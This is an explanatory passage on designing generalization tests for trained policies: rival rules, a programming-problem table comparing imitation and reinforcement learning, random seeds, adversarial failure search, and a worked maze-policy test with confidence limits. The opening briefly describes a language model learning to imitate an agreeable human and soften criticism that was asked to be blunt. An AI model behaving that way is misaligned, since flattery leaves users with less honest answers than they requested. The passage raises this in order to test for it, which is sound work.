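A tester should first list the rules, other than the principle, that the training data would have rewarded. For a language model trained to follow instructions, *Generalization Analogies* (2023) gives the example of "imitate an agreeable human", which training may not distinguish from "follow the instructions". For each of these rules, the test then needs inputs where following the rule would produce a different response from following the principle. For example, the tester could ask for blunt criticism, which an agreeable person might soften.

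Changing one factor at a time lets researchers trace a failure to its cause. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Generalization Spectrum* by training a language model on 64 programming problems and testing it on versions that had progressively less in common with the originals. They compared training methods at points where the model solved about the same share of the original problems, so that a method would not look more general just because the model had learned those problems better. The table gives the percentage solved.

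| Test problem | Before training | Imitating solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original problem | 26 | 69 | 71 |
| Same problem, different programming language | 24 | 44 | 63 |
| New story, same underlying task | 29 | 29 | 43 |
| Different problem of the same type | 24 | 18 | 32 |
| No deliberate connection | 22 | 20 | 34 |

Imitation improved performance in another programming language, but the gain disappeared when the story changed. Reinforcement learning kept part of its gain throughout. The last two groups also contained harder problems on average, so it is fairer to compare the model's scores before and after training within the same row.

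The test should also include easy items, because a policy can solve very hard Sudokus and fail on nearly complete ones. The tester should also retrain the policy with new random seeds, because one successful run may not be typical. In the racing experiment, 17 of 30 networks never learned to finish a lap of the first training track.

Finally, the tester should search actively for failures. The tester can train an adversary, as in Go. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that takes less computation because it searches for game situations where the policy does badly instead of training an opponent. If the developer repairs the failures found, someone has to run a new search against the repaired policy, because repeating the old attacks only tests whether those failures were fixed.

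### A worked design for a maze policy

Suppose a developer has trained a policy in the same way as DT-Net, on 9 by 9 mazes that have no loops and start at a dead end. The developer claims that the policy marks a shortest route in any maze up to 59 by 59, with or without loops. There are at least two rival explanations of what the policy learned: dead-end filling, and a version of it that works only if the start is a dead end.

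The tester makes 100 new mazes like those in training and edits copies of them to create the other 9 by 9 groups. The table shows how many mazes each rule would solve:

| Test group | Mazes | Shortest-path search | Dead-end filling | Filling that needs a dead-end start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Larger, 59 by 59 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Start moved to a cell with several open neighbours | 100 | 100 | 100 | Fewer than 100 |
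| One wall opened to make a loop | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Walls dark grey instead of black | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Goal moved next to the start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 59 by 59, start moved and wall opened | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The opened wall must not be beside the start, because that would give the start a second open neighbour and change two factors at once. If a loop creates two equally short routes, either counts as correct.

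Only three of the seven groups distinguish between the named rules, and the larger mazes alone don't distinguish between any of them. The dark grey walls and the nearby goals are meant to reveal faults nobody has predicted.

If the policy makes no mistakes, the upper limit on its failure rate is 2.95% for each group separately, or 4.8% if all seven limits must hold together with 95% confidence. The tester then repeats the training with ten seeds and collects 7,000 answers from the resulting policies. Even if all ten policies get every maze right, up to 26% of future training runs could produce a policy that gets some wrong.

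To search for failures, a program makes small changes to mazes the policy has solved, such as opening a wall or moving the start, and keeps the changes that make the network less certain of the correct route. It stops when the policy gives a wrong answer or after, say, 100,000 mazes per policy. Because these mazes aren't a random sample, a search that finds no failures can't be used to estimate the failure rate. The tester should report how many mazes the program tried and what changes it could make.

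The next step depends on which mazes the policy fails. If it fails only on mazes with loops, and leaves the loops in its answers, it has probably learned dead-end filling. The developer should add loops to the training mazes and retrain before concluding that the network can't learn shortest paths. If it fails only when the walls are grey, it may have a sound method but misread the picture, which retraining on several shades could check. If it fails only on the last group, it can handle each change separately but not all of them together, and the tester needs mazes that combine the changes in pairs to find which combination causes the failure.
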